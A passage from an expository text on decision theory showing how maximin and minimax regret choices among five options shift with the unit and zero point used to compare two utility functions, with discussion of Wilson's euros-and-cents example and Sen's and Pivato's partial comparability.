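If we only test a list of scales, we can miss scales between them where the choice changes. With two hypotheses, we can vary the unit continuously instead. We start from the range-normalized values V1 and V2 and multiply V2 by k. One U2 point then counts as 10k U1 points, and k = 1 is range normalization.

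With the worst options at zero, A and E have a lowest value of 0. The others have lowest values of

B: min(0.7, 0.5k), C: min(0.45, 0.6k), D: min(0.3, 0.8k).

When k is small, each option's lowest value is its V2 term, and D ranks first. D's lowest value never exceeds 0.3, so C overtakes D when 0.6k = 0.3, which is at k = 0.5. C's lowest value never exceeds 0.45, so B overtakes C when 0.5k = 0.45, which is at k = 0.9. The table gives the switch points for each zero point.

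| Zero point | Choice as k increases | Choice at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst option | D below 0.5, C from 0.5 to 0.9, B above 0.9 | B |
| Average option | B below 0.5, C above 0.5 | C |
| Status quo C | C for every k | C |
| Best option (minimax regret) | A below 0.3, B from 0.3 to 1.1, C from 1.1 to 1.75, D from 1.75 to 5, E above 5 | B |

When the worst options are set at zero, increasing k moves maximin's choice towards options with higher U1 and minimax regret's choice towards options with higher U2.

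Under both rules, a small departure from range normalization switches the choice from B to C. Maximin switches if U2's range is worth just over 10 per cent less than U1's, and minimax regret switches if U2's range is worth just over 10 per cent more. An agent that equalized the ranges by convention can't claim to know their relative importance that precisely, so it shouldn't report that its hypotheses support choosing B over C. It can instead report what the choice depends on, which for minimax regret is whether choosing A when U2 is correct would be more than 1.1 times as serious as choosing E when U1 is correct.

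If the switch point is nearby, a small error in the unit also adds little to the largest regret. B and C both have a largest regret of 0.55 at k = 1.1, and B's rises only to 0.6 at k = 1.2. This is less reassuring if k could plausibly be 3.

For a rule that adds up weighted values, the increase in a criterion's weight that makes two options tie is the leader's advantage in total value divided by the other option's advantage on that criterion. At k = 1, B's total of 1.2 beats D's by 0.1, and D is better by 0.3 under V2, so D draws level with B when k rises by 0.1/0.3, or one third. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) applies a formula of this kind to all 3,570 pairs of 85 retired coal sites to find the smallest change in a criterion's weight that would reverse each pair's order.

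The maximin choice also depends on the zero point. To test this, we keep k at 1, set the worst options to zero and add s to every V2 value. Maximin selects E if s is below −0.8, D from −0.8 to −0.3, C from −0.3 to −0.05, B from −0.05 to 0.7, and A above 0.7. Lowering the values by just over half a U2 point therefore changes the choice from B to C. Setting the average option to zero is equivalent to an s of −0.09, and setting the status quo to zero is equivalent to −0.15, so both lead to C.

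Varying k and s one at a time can make the choice look more robust than it is. B still wins if k alone falls to 0.95 or s alone falls to −0.03, but if both happen, B's lowest value is 0.445 and C wins with 0.45. With m hypotheses, maximin depends on m − 1 relative units and m − 1 relative shifts, so there are many more combinations to check. Minimax regret depends only on the relative units.

### Euros and cents

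Changes of unit are worth testing even when they look trivial. In an example from Wilson's *On the Variation of Max Regret with Respect to the Scaling*, switching from euros to cents reverses the minimax regret choice. A firm can make a product with a reputation score of 20 and a profit of €2 per unit, or one with a score of 44 and a profit of €1. The software advising the firm has only the information that €1 of profit is worth at least four reputation points. Its hypotheses are all the pairs of weights for reputation and profit that fit this information and add up to 1.

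With profit in euros, the largest regret is 4 for the first product and 1 for the second, so minimax regret selects the second. With profit in cents, the largest regret is about 19 for the first and 100 for the second, so it selects the first.

The conversion can affect the choice because not every pair of weights adjusts to it. The weights must still add up to 1, and restoring that total rescales different hypotheses by different amounts. By Wilson's formulas, the two products tie when the unit of money is one sixteenth of a euro, or 6.25 cents.

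Analysts can normalize such objectives in many reasonable ways, so Wilson calculates how much the largest regret can vary over a range of scales instead of defending one scale.

### Partial comparability

If an agent can narrow the exchange rate to a range, it can keep only the rankings that hold throughout that range. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, developed this idea for people's welfare. Economists had usually assumed that welfare was either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all, and Sen described a continuum of assumptions in between. In an example from Sen (1999), we can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without knowing an exact exchange rate between his utility and theirs.

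*Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes Sen's model, in which we add up people's utilities using weights that we know only to lie within a certain set. One option ranks above another if its total is higher for every allowed choice of weights. This settles more comparisons than unanimity does, but it can leave some options unranked.

Suppose U1 and U2 are equally probable and k is between 0.84 and 1.21, the range covered by the six units. B has the highest total across this range, because it beats A when k is above 0.6, D when k is below 1.33, E when k is below 1.4 and C when k is below 2.5. D's total also stays above those of C and E. But A and E switch order at k = 1, so they remain unranked. An agent that only has to pick one option doesn't need to rank them. Sen observes that rather limited comparability is often enough for a decision.

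Maximin is less decisive over the same range. With the worst options at zero, B and C both stay above the other three options, but they change places at k = 0.9, so neither ranks above the other across the whole range. They aren't tied, because a slight improvement in C would break a tie, whereas raising C's value under U1 from 0.45 to 0.46 would still leave it unranked against B.

*Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops a version of maximin for such cases. In one example, two people's utilities have the same unit, but their zero points may differ by up to δ. If the attainable utilities form a convex set, the rule keeps only the Pareto-optimal options that give the two people utilities within δ of each other. If δ is 0.1 and the agent in our example can randomize, it keeps the lotteries between B and D that give D a probability between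 1/7 and 3/7. Pivato concludes that even very weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most of the Pareto-optimal options.

How an agent should handle unranked options depends on whether the missing comparison is unknown or meaningless, a distinction Roberts draws. Pivato likens meaningless comparisons to special relativity, in which some events happen neither before nor after one another. If k has a true value, the agent can look for evidence about whether it is above 0.9. Otherwise, choosing either B or C isn't a mistake about k.

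In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) defend incomplete rankings, which some readers will find unsatisfactory. They argue that completeness is often too much to demand in practice, and that partial rankings can still help when people disagree, for example about how much inequality matters in a pandemic response.

### Adding every rescaled copy to the worst case

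An agent might try to avoid choosing a common scale by treating doubt about the scale like doubt about the hypotheses. It would add every shifted and rescaled copy of each utility function to its list and take the worst case over all of them.

If the list contains U1 − c for every positive c, then for any option x and any number L, some copy gives x a value below L. No option has a finite worst case, so maximin doesn't distinguish between them. Unlimited shrinking is also a problem for maximin, because with the worst options at zero, multiplying V2 by ever smaller positive numbers brings every option's worst case down to 0. Shifts and smaller copies don't affect minimax regret, but unlimited enlargement makes every option's largest regret infinite, as it did with amplified theories.

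Researchers who optimize against a set of possible utility functions avoid this by fixing the scale first. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) requires every utility function of a reward between a and b to satisfy u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1. Like the anchor outcomes in recommendation software, this method can't be used for U1 and U2, because they have different best and worst options.

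The remaining possibility is to limit the copies. Suppose V1 stays fixed, the worst options are at zero, and the list includes kV2 for every k from L to H. Since V2 is never negative, its smallest copy is always the lowest, and the worst case for x is

min(V1(x), L × V2(x)).

Maximin therefore uses only L. The regret of x under a copy of V2 is k(1 − V2(x)), which is largest when k = H, so the largest regret is

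max(1 − V1(x), H × (1 − V2(x))),

and minimax regret uses only H.

| Range of k | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | B | B |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | C | C |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | D | C |
| 0.8 to 2 | C | D |

Someone still has to choose L and H, and each rule behaves as if one of them were the correct scale. Values of k in the middle of the range, which may be the most plausible, have no effect.

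The result also depends on which function we keep fixed. Letting k range from 0.8 to 1.2 allows the same exchange rates as keeping V2 fixed and multiplying V1 by anything from 1/1.2 to 1/0.8. But the rescaled V1 is smallest when k = 1.2 and largest when k = 0.8, so each rule now uses the value of k that the other used before, and both select B instead of C. Shifts have the same problem, since maximin selects C if we add anything from −0.1 to 0.1 to V2, but B if we add it to V1 instead.

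An agent using minimax regret can avoid this asymmetry by dividing each option's largest regret at a given k by the smallest that any option achieves at that k. Rescaling both functions together doesn't change this ratio, so it doesn't matter which function's scale is fixed. For k between 0.8 and 1.2, B's largest regret is never more than 9 per cent above the smallest achievable, while C's can be 38 per cent above it. B is therefore the safer choice for an agent unsure of k within that range.

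This method also needs limits on k. Wilson studies when ratios of this kind can grow without bound, and here every option's ratio can if k can be any positive number. As k approaches 0, only A's largest regret approaches 0. As k increases, the largest regret of every option except E grows without limit.
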